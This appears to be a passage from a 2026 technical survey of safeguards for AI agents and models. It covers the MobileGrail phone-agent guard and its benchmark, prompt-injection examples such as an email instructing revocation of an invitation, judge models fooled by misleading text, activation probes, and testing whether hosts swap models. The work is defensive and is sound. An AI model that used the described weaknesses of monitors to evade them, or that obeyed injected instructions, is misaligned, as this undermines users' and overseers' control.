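For each proposed action, MobileGrail reads the user's request, the current screenshot, the text of the elements on the screen, the action itself and up to three earlier screenshots with their actions. It cannot access the agent's instructions or reasoning. Three earlier screenshots are too few to check the payment to Daniel, because by step 6 the WhatsApp screen from step 2 is no longer included. MobileGrail therefore also keeps a running record of the task and rewrites it at every step.

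MobileGrail's record has one section for what the user has authorised, including details the agent has looked up and their sources, and another for instructions and actions the user has not authorised. In one example, the user asks the agent to check whether a colleague's pending invitation matches the details in an email. The email contains those details but also an instruction to revoke the invitation. MobileGrail records the colleague's address and role as authorised information and the revocation as unauthorised, so the agent can use the email's facts without treating its instruction as the user's. The record also lists completed operations, so the guard can detect when the agent is about to send the same report twice or delete photos before backing them up.

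Zhang and colleagues tested how much this record contributes, using 35 pairs of cases in which the action was the same but the user had authorised it in only one. A version with the full record judged both cases correctly in 22 pairs, while a version without the sections on authorisation did so in 7.

#### Separate labels for "unsafe" and "block"

For each action, MobileGrail decides whether to label it "unsafe" and whether to "block" it. It should label an action "unsafe" only if that action itself commits the violation. In the example of Daniel's money, that action is tapping "Confirm" at step 9. MobileGrail may block earlier, starting with the first action that doesn't fit any legitimate reading of the request, which here is selecting the wrong contact at step 6. Blocking is optional from step 6 to step 8 and mandatory at step 9.

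Earlier guards had only one label, so to make them intervene early, developers had to label preparatory steps as unsafe, even opening an app. A guard that learns from such labels will also block legitimate tasks that begin the same way.

Even with two labels, it can be hard to tell when a violation occurs. In Dropbox, tapping "Delete link" opens a confirmation screen, but tapping "Share" after choosing a recipient shares the file immediately. The training therefore doesn't penalise the guard for labelling an unauthorised action unsafe if the action looked final but led to a confirmation screen.

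The MobileGrail team built 32 apps, 22 of them imitations, that recorded what each action changed. A violation counted only if the change had actually happened, for example if money had moved. The team kept 9 of the apps out of training to test MobileGrail on unfamiliar ones. It first trained MobileGrail to reproduce example answers that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had written for 21,605 steps. It then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by rewarding good decisions, to improve the timing of MobileGrail's blocks. The penalty for allowing a violation was twice the penalty for blocking too early.

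#### Results on paired tasks

The benchmark, MobileVeto, contains 210 task records with at least one violation each. Each record has a legitimate counterpart in which the agent performs the same operation with the user's permission, or with acceptable content in place of prohibited content. A guard that blocks every transfer would do well on the records with violations but terribly on their legitimate counterparts. Most of the tasks use apps that were not in MobileGrail's training data.

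| | MobileGrail, 2 billion parameters | Same model before this training | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemini 3.8 Flash, in the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Violations intercepted** | 76.2% | 64.5% | 80.7% | 95.5% |
| **Violations allowed** | 20.3% | 34.1% | 11.7% | 3.4% |
| **Violations with a premature block** | 5.2% | 58.6% | 35.2% | 13.4% |
| **Legitimate tasks blocked at least once** | 15.7% | 75.7% | 17.1% | 7.6% |

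The first two rows don't add up to 100% because an interception counts only if the guard both blocks the action and labels it unsafe.

Training reduced how often MobileGrail blocked legitimate tasks more than it improved detection of violations. Before training, the model intercepted nearly two-thirds of violations but also blocked three-quarters of the legitimate tasks. If anything, the comparison puts MobileGrail at a disadvantage, because the other three models received longer instructions with rules for specific apps.

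It still allowed about 59 of 290 violations, roughly six times as many as Gemini did, and interrupted 33 of the 210 legitimate tasks. It did almost as well on unfamiliar apps (76.0% intercepted) as on familiar ones (76.7%). But the same team built all the test apps and scenarios with the same methods, so real apps may be harder.

The speed measurements come from a different version, which the team trained without reinforcement learning to give shorter reasons and compressed to 4 bits. On a Snapdragon 8 Elite phone processor, it took a median of 4.7 seconds to check each action, compared with 5.1 seconds for Gemini called from the same device. This version intercepted 71.4% of violations, so MobileGrail's best speed and best accuracy come from different models. It needed up to 3.7 gibibytes of memory. At 4.7 seconds a step, checking the nine-step payment would add about 42 seconds.

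MobileGrail also guarded a live agent on the 110 tasks of another benchmark, GhostEI-Bench. Fully successful attacks fell from 13 to 3. Completed tasks rose from 48 to 58 because the agent could use the guard's feedback to return to its original task. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18, including some that the guard had stopped halfway.

### A guard trained for one kind of harm may miss another

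Before agents became common, developers built many guard models to recognise harmful content, such as instructions for violence. Ray tested one of them, Meta's Llama-Guard-3-8B, on two sets of agent tasks. It flagged 85% of the violations in a curated set of 60 tool calls and wrongly blocked 9% of the legitimate ones. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of injected instructions, it flagged only 54% of the violations, with a similar false-block rate of 10%.

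The second set had only 35 instructions, so 54% is 19 instructions. The guard also received each instruction without its context. No guard can tell from the words alone whether an instruction to send a file to an address came from the user, in which case it may be ordinary, or from a web page, in which case it may be an attack.

Another experiment by Ray supports this explanation. It used 123 pairs of identical actions and changed only whether the instruction came from the user or from untrusted content. A judge with half a billion parameters always gave both actions in a pair the same score. One with 3 billion rated the unauthorised action as riskier in 15 pairs, and one with 7 billion did so in 116. The checker therefore needs both the context and enough capability to use it.

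A guard can also score well on safety by blocking most of an agent's actions. In 949 simulated tasks, a 3-billion-parameter judge reduced successful attacks on a local agent from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's actions. The share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%. In the 560 office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a guard, the judge blocked 85% of actions. A larger judge with a more lenient threshold blocked only 12% of actions overall, but successful attacks fell only from 45 to 30, a difference that could be due to chance.

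### Requiring both a person and a model

For risky actions, Buterin proposes a new kind of two-factor confirmation, in which a human and a language model must both approve. The human can overrule the model, but only after a delay or some other inconvenience. Low-risk actions don't need confirmation. His agent can read messages freely, and he considers it reasonable to let an agent spend up to $100 a day without approval. He would also limit the number and content of these small payments, because they could otherwise leak private data.

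He argues that people are absent-minded, can fall for tricks and don't study databases of past scams, while models make mistakes and are vulnerable to attacks designed for them. He hopes that the two fail in distinct ways. How much the rule helps depends on whether he is right. If the person misses a share *h* of bad actions and the model misses a share *m*, then

*larger of 0 and (h + m − 1) ≤ share that both miss ≤ smaller of h and m*

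Suppose two tools must both approve an action before it runs, and each misses 20% of bad actions. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of bad actions get past both, but if they miss the same actions, 20% still get through. Requiring two approvals also increases false alarms. If each tool wrongly rejects 10% of legitimate actions, together they reject between 10% and 20%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

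The user and the model will probably catch somewhat different mistakes. The user may remember that a contact changed his number last week, which the model could not know. A user who has to confirm fifty actions may get bored and stop checking them carefully, but boredom doesn't affect the model. In one of Buterin's trials, he asked the model to send an email, which it identified as a scam attempt. It refused the first time and warned him the second time.

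But people and models often rely on the same information. If the confirmation window says only "Send $30 to Daniel", the user will approve the transfer to the wrong number, and so will a guard model that lacks the earlier WhatsApp screen. The window should therefore show the full number and where the agent found it. Ideally, the user should also decide before reading the model's verdict, since people may look less carefully after seeing an approval.

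Different models can fail together. Ray exposed 11 judge models from several companies to the same misleading text. For eight of them, the share of violations they missed rose significantly, by 20 to 60 percentage points. A second model is therefore a weaker safeguard than it would be if the models made mistakes independently. Caps and revocation rules are a useful third check because they don't depend on a judge's reading of the text, so they were immune to this manipulation.

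There is much less evidence about human review. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* includes human approval in its design, but its experiment with a real model didn't test that part. Ray's theory covers human review only by assuming that the reviewer never approves a violation. Buterin's rule is sensible, but he says himself that his assumption about distinct failures is still a hope.

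False alarms could also make the person check less carefully. If one task in 100 contained a violation and a guard performed as MobileGrail did on its benchmark, a person reviewing its blocks would see roughly 20 false alarms for every real violation. The ratio would probably be lower in practice, because the benchmark's legitimate tasks all involve sensitive operations, but anyone who gets mostly false alarms will be tempted to approve the next one without reading it. This is a good reason to ask for confirmation only when an action could do serious harm or would be hard to reverse.

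### Who controls the checker

If the agent's provider also runs the only check on it, one bad update or one break-in can disable both the agent and the check. The provider's classifiers may also miss things the user cares about. For example, a provider that also sells flights has little reason to stop its agent from booking a more expensive ticket through the provider's site, but a checker on the user's laptop could block it. Buterin would like many groups to maintain open-source scam-detection models based on different values, so that users have a real choice.

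The privacy argument for a local checker is weaker when the agent is a remote model, because the agent's provider already receives the user's screens. The checker then only avoids showing them to a second company. The full privacy benefit requires a local agent as well.

Running a checker locally doesn't make it completely independent either. MobileGrail sends nothing to Google, but it was trained on answers from Google's Gemini. If Gemini also controls the agent, the checker may miss some of the same problems as the agent. The reinforcement learning reduces this risk because it uses the recorded effects of actions, not only Gemini's answers.

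The main objection to small local checkers is that they are weaker, and MobileGrail's results support this. A user who replaced Gemini with MobileGrail would let through about six times as many violations. By contrast, *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, reports that its guard models, with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, perform comparably to GPT-5.4 at judging records of agents' behaviour. Its developers did this evaluation themselves, partly on benchmarks they built. When used as a live guard, the model reviews the record before the agent delivers its final response, but by then the agent may already have taken actions such as sending an email.

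Size seems to matter most among the smallest models. Ray set several judges to miss at most 10% of the violations in the curated set and measured how many legitimate actions they blocked. The judge with half a billion parameters had to block everything. The one with 3 billion blocked 58%, the one with 7 billion 3% and the one with 32 billion 4%. This was a small test. At 4 bits, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up only 3.5 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop can easily handle.

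Laptops with a powerful GPU can run larger models. Qwen3.5-27B would need 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, and on MobileGrail's benchmark it allowed 11.7% of violations, compared with MobileGrail's 20.3%. It often blocked too early, but MobileGrail's training largely fixed this problem in a smaller model of the same family.

The objection applies mainly to replacing a stronger check with a weaker one. A user can run a local checker in addition to the provider's, so that either can block an action. The extra checker will block more legitimate actions, but it should rarely let more violations through. It occasionally can, because a blocked agent may try something else. When Ray ran the same 389 tasks with and without the 3-billion-parameter judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 succeeded only with it.

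## How latency and bandwidth decide where a check can run

A remote server can do the checking only if the whole decision, including the time the data spends travelling, is fast enough for the task. A payment can wait several seconds for a checker on a laptop, but there is far less time to check a robot arm that is about to hit something. Most of the recent measurements come from robotics, where a late answer can make a robot drop or hit something.

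### The delay of one decision

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PhyAI*, break the delay into five parts:

*total delay = sensing + transfer + queueing + inference + action*

Sensing is the time spent capturing an image and preparing it for the model. Transfer is the time it takes to send the data to the processor and return the result. Queueing is the wait while the processor handles other requests, and action is the time it takes to pass the result to the controller that drives the motors. The margin is the deadline minus the total delay. Wang and colleagues advise engineers to measure how often the margin falls below zero, because a good average can hide many late decisions.

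Local running removes the network part of the transfer and usually the queue. Sensing and action take as long as before, and inference often takes longer because a robot or phone has a weaker processor than a server. Running locally is therefore faster only if

*extra inference time on the local processor < network transfer + queueing at the server*

If a control loop makes 50 decisions a second and each has to finish before the next starts, all five parts together have 20 milliseconds. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) measured a median round trip of 9 milliseconds on a gigabit local network, which would leave 11 for everything else. But the slowest 1% of round trips took 41 milliseconds or more. At 50 decisions a second, the loop would miss a deadline about every two seconds, however fast the server is.

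The amount of data matters too:

*transfer time = bytes × 8 ÷ network bandwidth in bits per second*

A 250-kilobyte image takes about 133 milliseconds to send at 15 megabits a second and 7 milliseconds at 300. *INAR-VL* (Šabanović, Maliakel and Brandić, 2026) uses these figures for a system that answers questions about images and stops using the cloud when bandwidth drops below 15 megabits a second. In the loop that makes 50 decisions a second, sending the image would take all 20 milliseconds available for each decision, even at 100 megabits a second. MobileGrail needs 4.7 seconds to check a phone agent's action, so an extra 133 milliseconds would hardly matter.

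Large robot models rarely have to meet a 20-millisecond deadline because each call returns a series of movements, known as an action chunk. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of π0, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The robot's software calls π0 twice a second, and the robot carries out one chunk until the next is ready. Longer chunks allow for slower models, but the last movements in a chunk are based on an image that may be out of date.

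### Does running locally remove the delay?

Brookings' August 2026 commentary *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that a delay of a few tens of milliseconds is unacceptable for navigating an electric vehicle or a rescue drone, and that running open-weight models on the device would eliminate the delays of remote computing. The argument accounts for the time it takes to transfer data but not the time it takes to run the model.

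Some evidence supports the first half of the argument. In *Offload or Overload*, Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026) tested whether a pair of robot arms could pass a roll of tape from one to the other and put it in a box within 70 seconds. π0.5, a newer version of π0, controlled the arms from a DGX Spark, one of the small desktop computers that Buterin tested, which served as a nearby server. With an ideal connection, the arms succeeded in 80% of attempts. When the researchers added a variable network delay averaging 10 milliseconds each way, success fell to 70%. Replacing the Spark with a faster processor, Nvidia's A100 data-centre GPU, brought success back to 80% with the delay still in place.

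The drop from 80% to 70% is weak evidence by itself. Pohland and colleagues ran each onboard test 20 times, so the difference would be two runs. A navigation test resembles the Brookings examples more closely. A small wheeled robot had to turn a corner and avoid an obstacle missing from its map, and the same added delay reduced its success from 100% to 80%.

The robot did even worse, succeeding 70% of the time, when the obstacle-mapping software ran on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small onboard computer. This avoided network delay, but the computer sometimes took up to half a second to update the map. With either of two larger onboard computers, the robot succeeded every time.

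Performance on the tape task also depended on the processor. Each call to π0.5 took about 60 milliseconds on the A100, 144 on a Jetson Thor (Nvidia's current high-end computer for robots), and 440 on the older Jetson Orin. By the inequality above, the A100 would be faster than the Orin unless the network and queue added more than 380 milliseconds. With the Orin, the robot ran out of movements before the next chunk was ready, so its arms moved in jerks and it succeeded only 30% of the time. The Thor delivered chunks on time, so the A100's extra speed brought no further gain, and the robot succeeded 80% of the time with either processor.

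#### When a server is faster

Adamopoulos and colleagues compared a Thor on the robot with two server GPUs, the RTX 6000 Pro and the H100, reached over WiFi 7. Across four models, the servers' total latency, including the network, was at best about a third of the Thor's. But the researchers limited the Thor to 70 watts, although it can draw up to 130. They also had a reason to argue for servers, since their paper presents a system for running robot models on them.

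*How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) calculates the delay of π0 for many combinations of processor and network. The table gives some of the results. The B100 is a data-centre GPU.

| Where the model runs | Connection | Calculated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson Thor on the robot | None | 53 ms |
| B100 in a nearby server | WiFi 7 | 8 ms |
| B100 in a nearby server | 5G | 28 ms |
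| B100 in a nearby server | 4G | 73 ms |
| B100 in a fast cloud | Wired | 23 ms |
| B100 in a distant cloud | 4G | 273 ms |

On-device inference did better than server inference only when the mobile connection was slow or the data centre was distant. Jiang and colleagues work at Nvidia, which sells both the robot computers and the server GPUs, so the company has no obvious reason to favour either.

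Their calculation assumes that every chip reaches its theoretical limits, and real systems are slower. An optimised version of π0 on a gaming GPU, the RTX 4090, reached 73% to 83% of the calculated speed. For π0 on the Thor, the calculation gave 53 milliseconds, but Wang and colleagues measured 121 with their own optimised software and 321 with the official version. The set-ups may differ in detail, but the calculation doesn't seem to underestimate the speed of on-robot inference.

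A factory buys a server so that many robots can share it, but if the server batches their requests, each robot waits longer. Wang and colleagues found that π0.5 took 22.6 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU for a single request and 320 milliseconds for a batch of 32. The larger batch raised the GPU's output from 44 to 100 requests a second, but each robot still had to wait the full 320 milliseconds. A Thor running the same model for one robot would have taken about 135 milliseconds.

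The operator can prevent such waits by limiting the load. Adamopoulos and colleagues served up to 64 robots from one machine with four GPUs while answering at least 98% of requests on time. An arm can tolerate one late answer in 50 if it still has movements left in its current chunk, but a check meant to prevent a collision can't.

#### When the local model is slow or less accurate

Local models also vary widely in speed. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open robot models on a Thor, one of them in two versions. A call took between 77 milliseconds and 6.3 seconds. Only 10 of the 19 configurations produced movements as fast as the simulated robot carried them out, at 20 a second. Even this test favors slow models that return many movements per call, because it divides the length of the call by the number of movements.

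The number of parameters explained at most 15% of the variation in latency. GR00T N1.7 and VLA-0 have 3.1 and 3.8 billion parameters, but VLA-0 was 53 times slower because it outputs its movements as text, one token at a time. Three software optimisations made π0.5 run 7.2 times faster on the same Thor. A user whose local check is too slow may therefore be able to speed it up without moving it to a server.

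A smaller local model may also give worse answers. In tests by Šabanović and colleagues, local models with 2 billion parameters answered 66.5% of questions about images correctly, in an average of 824 milliseconds. Cloud models with 8 billion parameters answered 74.4% correctly but took 2,408 milliseconds. The network and the researchers' encrypted tunnel to the server accounted for about 2,000 of those milliseconds, and the GPU for at most 323. Over an ordinary fast connection, the cloud models would probably have been both faster and more accurate.

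As a compromise, their routing software examines each image and question for 10 to 30 milliseconds and keeps the easy ones on the device. The system handled 36% of requests locally, answered 72.1% of all requests correctly and cut the average delay by about a quarter compared with using only the cloud.

In *VLA-ULAP*, Cao, Oi and colleagues (2026) replace some calls to a large remote model with a local predictor of 7.4 million parameters, which uses fresh camera images each time. Two such predictors working together took 20.7 milliseconds on a Jetson Orin Nano. In four simulated tests, the arrangement removed 45% to 77% of the remote calls and kept at least 95% of the original success rate. In two further simulated tasks, where the scene changed as the robot moved, it beat π0.5 alone by 11 and 15.5 percentage points.

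Brookings is thus right that tens of milliseconds can matter, especially when the surroundings change. But running a model locally shortens the total delay only if the device is fast enough, and the 2026 studies suggest that a good server on a good network is often faster. On-device speed also doesn't depend on open weights, since a company can install its own closed model in the machines it sells, as the robot maker Figure AI does with Helix. Open weights let the buyer choose a different model or run a check that the manufacturer didn't supply.

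Onboard computing also shortens a robot's battery life. The Stretch 3, a mobile robot in the study by Pohland and colleagues, has batteries that hold 216 watt-hours, and its sensors and motors draw 30 watts. It could run for six hours with a 6-watt computer that only transmits data, but for 2.4 hours with an onboard computer that draws 60 watts.

### Why the safety filter stays on the robot

Brookings' point about outages is stronger than its point about delay, because a faster server can compensate for a slow network but not for a lost connection. A robot therefore needs some way to stay safe offline, even if it normally relies on a remote model.

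Zhong and colleagues at a Chinese robotics company designed a system around this requirement. Software on the robot proposes up to 16 possible movements. A predictive model estimates how each would turn out, including the risk of a collision, and ranks them. A safety filter, called a shield, rejects any movement that breaks a fixed rule, and the robot carries out the best-ranked movement that remains. The predictive model can run on a server, but the shield always runs on the robot.

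The shield contains no trained model. It makes eight checks, including whether the robot's body would pass through an obstacle, whether a joint would exceed its limits and whether the robot could still brake in time afterwards. If no movement passes, the robot stops. It can then back up, look for other movements or ask a person to take over. The design resembles the hard-coded layer that Rüb and Gerhards proposed for devices such as boilers, but Zhong and colleagues measured how theirs performs.

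| | On the robot | With a nearby server |
|---|---|---|
| **Shield** | 14 ms | 14 ms, still on the robot |
| **Whole decision, median** | 590 ms | 165 ms |
| **Whole decision, slowest 1%** | 870 ms or more | 310 ms or more |
| **Decisions that missed a 300 ms limit** | Not applicable | 0.4% |

The server made the whole decision more than three times faster. A robot moving at 2 metres a second covers 33 centimetres in 165 milliseconds and 1.2 metres in 590 milliseconds. It covers less than 3 centimetres in the 14 milliseconds the shield needs.

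If decisions follow one another at the median pace of 165 milliseconds, the 0.4% that are late amount to one about every 40 seconds. The robot therefore never waits for the server. It uses the latest ranking, and if that is too old or the connection drops, it continues with its own proposals and the shield. Its choices then get worse, but the same rules still apply to every movement.

Zhong and colleagues simulated 600 attempts at household-style tasks with each version of the system. Without any check, the robot collided in 18% of attempts and completed 54%. The shield alone reduced collisions to 4% but hardly changed the completion rate. Adding the predictive model to the shield raised completions to 62% and lowered collisions to 3%. With the predictive model alone, the robot collided in 9% of attempts. Most of the protection came from the shield, which is small enough to run locally, and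 most of the improvement in completions came from the predictive model, which can run elsewhere.

On its own, the shield raised the share of attempts in which the robot got stuck from 12% to 17%. It also can't account for conditions missing from the robot's data, such as a glass door that the depth sensor misses, a heavy load that lengthens the braking distance or a person who steps into the robot's path after the check. The researchers haven't yet tested the full system on a real robot.

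### Sending video to a remote check

A remote check also needs a connection that can carry all the data it uses. For the tape task, Pohland and colleagues sent video from three cameras without loss of quality, at 640 by 480 pixels and 30 frames a second. This took about 100 megabits a second, but the 5G connection in Jiang and colleagues' calculations can upload only 80. Their WiFi 6 connection, at 560 megabits a second, could carry the video from at most five such robots.

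Lossy compression cut the video to 12 megabits a second at one setting and 6.5 at another, but the arms then succeeded less often. In another test, a robot mapped a room from its camera images, and the researchers counted how many of 59 objects the map still contained when they sent fewer images. The stream took 20 megabits a second at 15 images a second. Reducing the rate to one image a second cut that to 1.8 megabits, but the map then contained only 71% of the objects, and a remote checker using it would have had no information about the rest.

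A local check can process the full video and send only its result. A message that a person is blocking the robot's path takes up a few dozen bytes, so the operator can still collect reports from a whole fleet, but can't verify them without the video.

### Monitors that read a model's activations

The guard models in the previous section read text and screenshots. A monitor can also read the activations of the model it is checking, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a token. The simplest such monitor is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation *a* from one layer by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

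*score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b*

Developers train the weights and the constant *b* on labelled examples, so that a high score indicates, for example, a request for help with a cyberattack.

#### How much data activations take up

DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, has 61 layers, each of which produces 7,168 values per token. At 2 bytes per value, that makes

*61 × 7,168 × 2 = 874,496 bytes*

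or about 0.87 megabytes per token. The token's text takes up around 4 bytes. The table shows how long it would take to send the data for a conversation of 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long report.

| Data sent | Size | At 15 megabits/s | At 300 megabits/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Text** | 40 kilobytes | 0.02 seconds | 0.001 seconds |
| **Activations of one layer** | 143 megabytes | 76 seconds | 4 seconds |
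| **Activations of all layers** | 8.7 gigabytes | 78 minutes | 4 minutes |

A monitor that reads text can run almost anywhere. One that reads every layer has to be on the same machine as the model or connected to it by a very fast network. A probe that needs only one layer falls in between. If the model writes 60 tokens a second, that layer produces about 7 megabits of activations a second, which many home connections could carry. But there is little reason to send them to another machine, because the probe is small enough to run alongside the model.

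Jiang and colleagues found a similar problem when they calculated the effect of splitting a robot model between a server and the robot. The server would have to send its key-value cache to the robot, which would take 44 milliseconds over WiFi 7 and 258 milliseconds over 5G. Running the whole model on the server and sending back only the movements would take 8 milliseconds over WiFi 7 and 28 milliseconds over 5G.

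#### What the monitors cost and how well they work

A probe on one layer of DeepSeek-V3 needs 7,168 multiplications per token. The model uses 37 billion weights per token, about five million times as many. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues used artificial examples to train probes to recognise conversations that could lead to significant harm. The probes also worked on realistic conversations. They did about as well as medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the same task, with roughly a millionth of the computation.

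Probes can fail on inputs unlike those they were trained on. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026) that existing designs trained on short inputs worked poorly on long ones. New designs and more varied training data helped. Combining a probe with a language model as a second check gave high accuracy with the least computation. Anthropic's similar system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), combines probes with separate classifiers. It used one-fortieth of the computation needed to run a full classifier on every exchange, and refused 0.05% of real traffic.

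Google and Anthropic tested their own systems, so outsiders have reason to want independent results. But both cases show that activation monitoring doesn't require open weights or local deployment. A provider has the activations on its own servers and can run a probe there with almost no extra computation.

Users can also run a probe on an open-weight model, on any machine where they control the software that runs it. Someone who receives only text from a hosted service has no activations to probe, even if the model's weights are open.

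A user can also feed a closed model's answers into a local open-weight model and probe the local model's activations. This may reveal that an answer contains something dangerous, but it can't show what the closed model was computing when it wrote the answer.

Each probe is specific to one model. A user who fine-tunes or compresses the weights should test the probe again, because the activations it reads will have shifted. Users can also remove a probe from their own machines, so a local activation monitor can warn those who want to know when their model is going wrong, but it won't stop deliberate misuse.

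### When a local check wins

The case for running a check locally is clearest when the check has a hard deadline that the network sometimes misses. The slowest round trips matter more than the average, and the number of decisions matters too. Missing 1% of deadlines is tolerable for an assistant that drafts ten emails a day, but not for a controller that makes 50 decisions a second. The local processor also has to meet the deadline, which favours small filters over large guard models.

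Link failure can justify a local check even without a tight deadline, if the system can't safely wait for the link to return. An agent that loses contact with its checker before a payment can hold the payment, but a drone that loses contact in the air still has to stay up, avoid obstacles and land, so the rules for doing this have to be on board.

When a check has to read a lot of data, it makes sense to run it close to where the data is produced. Camera video is produced on the robot, and activations are produced on the machine that runs the model, which may belong to a provider. An email or a proposed payment is so small that bandwidth gives no reason to check it locally.

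Confidentiality can matter more than speed or accuracy. A hospital may accept a slower or less accurate local check to avoid sending video of patients to another company. The local check protects confidentiality only if the rest of the system is local too, or if the check removes the sensitive parts before anything leaves the building.

If none of these conditions applies, a remote check is often better because it can use a larger model. The user can still keep a few fixed rules on the device, such as a spending cap. These rules take almost no time to run and keep working when the server doesn't respond.

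## Confirming which model is running and what it may hide

A user who downloads a model can confirm exactly which file they have, while a user who reaches a model through a provider has to infer its identity from its answers or rely on special hardware in the data centre. Even when users are certain which model is running, they may not know everything its developer trained it to do.

### What a hash confirms

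A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint called a hash. SHA-256, the most common one for model files, produces a 256-bit hash, which programs display as 64 letters and digits. Changing a single weight changes about half of the hash's bits, and nobody is known to have found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

The lawyer who downloaded gpt-oss-20b can compute the hash of her copy and compare it with the one on the download page. A laptop takes about a minute to hash the 14 gigabytes. If the two hashes match, her file is identical to the published one. But an attacker who controls the download page could replace both the file and the hash, so it is safer to get the hash from a second source or to check a digital signature that only the publisher could have made.

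The developer's hash is of little use once someone else has converted the model. A 4-bit copy that a volunteer made from 16-bit weights will have a different hash from the original, so a mismatch doesn't show whether the volunteer changed anything else. The user can either trust the volunteer or download the original and compress it herself. Each hash also covers only one file. A model comes with several others, including a template that puts the user's messages in the format the model learned, and a faulty template can make the model's answers worse even if the weights are genuine.

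A matching hash gives no information about how the model behaves. If a developer trained a model to insert security holes into code for certain customers and then published its weights, the file would still match its hash.

### The same model on different hosts

A host could swap the weights, compress them further, add hidden instructions or change the settings that control how randomly the model picks tokens, and its customers would see only the text it returns. *compar:IA* (2026) reports that the operators of the French government's website for comparing chatbots can't verify whether a closed model's answer comes from the model alone or also from routing and other processing. Some hosts of open-weight models may also serve them at 8 bits or fewer without clearly saying so.

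Moonshot AI found such differences when users complained about the benchmark scores of its Kimi K2 Thinking model. Many cases came from wrong sampling settings. But when Moonshot compared its own API with those of other companies hosting the same weights, it found further discrepancies, which Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* calls "widespread". Moonshot now offers six checks. The first confirms that a host enforces the right settings, and the others test image reading, long mathematical solutions, tool calls and programming. The long solutions expose memory bugs and compression damage that short tests miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, which is too expensive for most customers. Moonshot competes with these hosts, so it has a reason to publicize their faults. But it has published all the checks except the programming test, so the hosts can dispute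 its results.

Even an honest host can get different results by accident. In a benchmark of tool calls, which are a model's requests to run another program, a model served through Moonshot's API made 1,286 calls without a format error. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recounts that the results were very different when a developer first ran the same model on vLLM, a serving program. The choice of inference program alone can change a model's outputs. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) tested this by running five open-weight models on five popular inference programs while keeping everything else fixed.

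The outputs of a single host can also change from week to week. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a tool that repeatedly samples a service and raises an alert when the distribution of answers shifts. In November 2025, almost every check of Kimi K2 on the host DeepInfra triggered an alert, while Moonshot's own service triggered none. In December the tool flagged another host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved the model to different hardware after a machine failed. The number of other customers using a service can also affect its answers, because processing requests in larger or smaller batches can slightly change the rounding. A shift in the answers is therefore a reason to ask the host what happened, but it doesn't prove that the host swapped the model.

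It is less clear how much these differences affect quality. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 services offering gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two published models. Its table shows accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, ranging from 41.5% to 51.0%, and the paper attributes the gap to hosts that compress the weights to 8 bits. These results may be unreliable, because the paper elsewhere gives the gap as 12.5 points instead of 9.5, and the competition has only 30 problems. The paper also treats a 16-bit version as the original, although OpenAI released most of the weights at just over 4 bits.

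Hosts also differ in ways that don't involve the weights. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, examined requests from late 2025 at a company that routes them between hosts. List prices for the same model were fairly similar, but hosts varied more in speed, the length of text they accepted and how they reported errors. A host with a low length limit may be unable to process a long contract even if it runs the right model.

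### Testing whether a host has swapped the model

An outsider can test for a swap statistically, by asking a service many questions and comparing its answers with those of the genuine model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they contain the same token. They then calculate

*distance = average similarity within the host's answers + average similarity within the genuine answers − 2 × average similarity between the two groups*

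If both groups of answers come from the same model, an answer from the host resembles the genuine answers about as much as it resembles the host's other answers, and the distance between the groups is close to zero. The test flags the host when the distance is larger than it would be in 95% of cases where the host is honest.

With an average of 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models the researchers had compressed or watermarked. It caught every swap between models from different families, but only about three-quarters of swaps between some closely related Llama models. In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial services for Llama models, for less than a dollar each, and found that 11 gave different answers from Meta's published weights. Some of the 11 were further from the genuine model than an entirely different model would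 have been. The test can't determine whether the cause was compression, a bug or something else.

A dishonest host might notice that a customer keeps sending the same 25 prompts, and answer those with the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a test that looks like normal use. The auditor sends each ordinary prompt to the host only once, generates many answers to it with the genuine weights, and ranks the host's answer among them by its probability under the genuine model. Over many prompts, an honest host's answers should be spread evenly across the ranks.

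#### When only some requests go to a cheaper model

A host could also save money by sending only a tenth of its requests to a cheaper model, which is harder to detect. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for individual answers that the genuine model would be unlikely to write. Their test runs the genuine weights on each answer and adds up how surprising each token is, meaning how low a probability the model gave it. It then calculates

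*score = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation*

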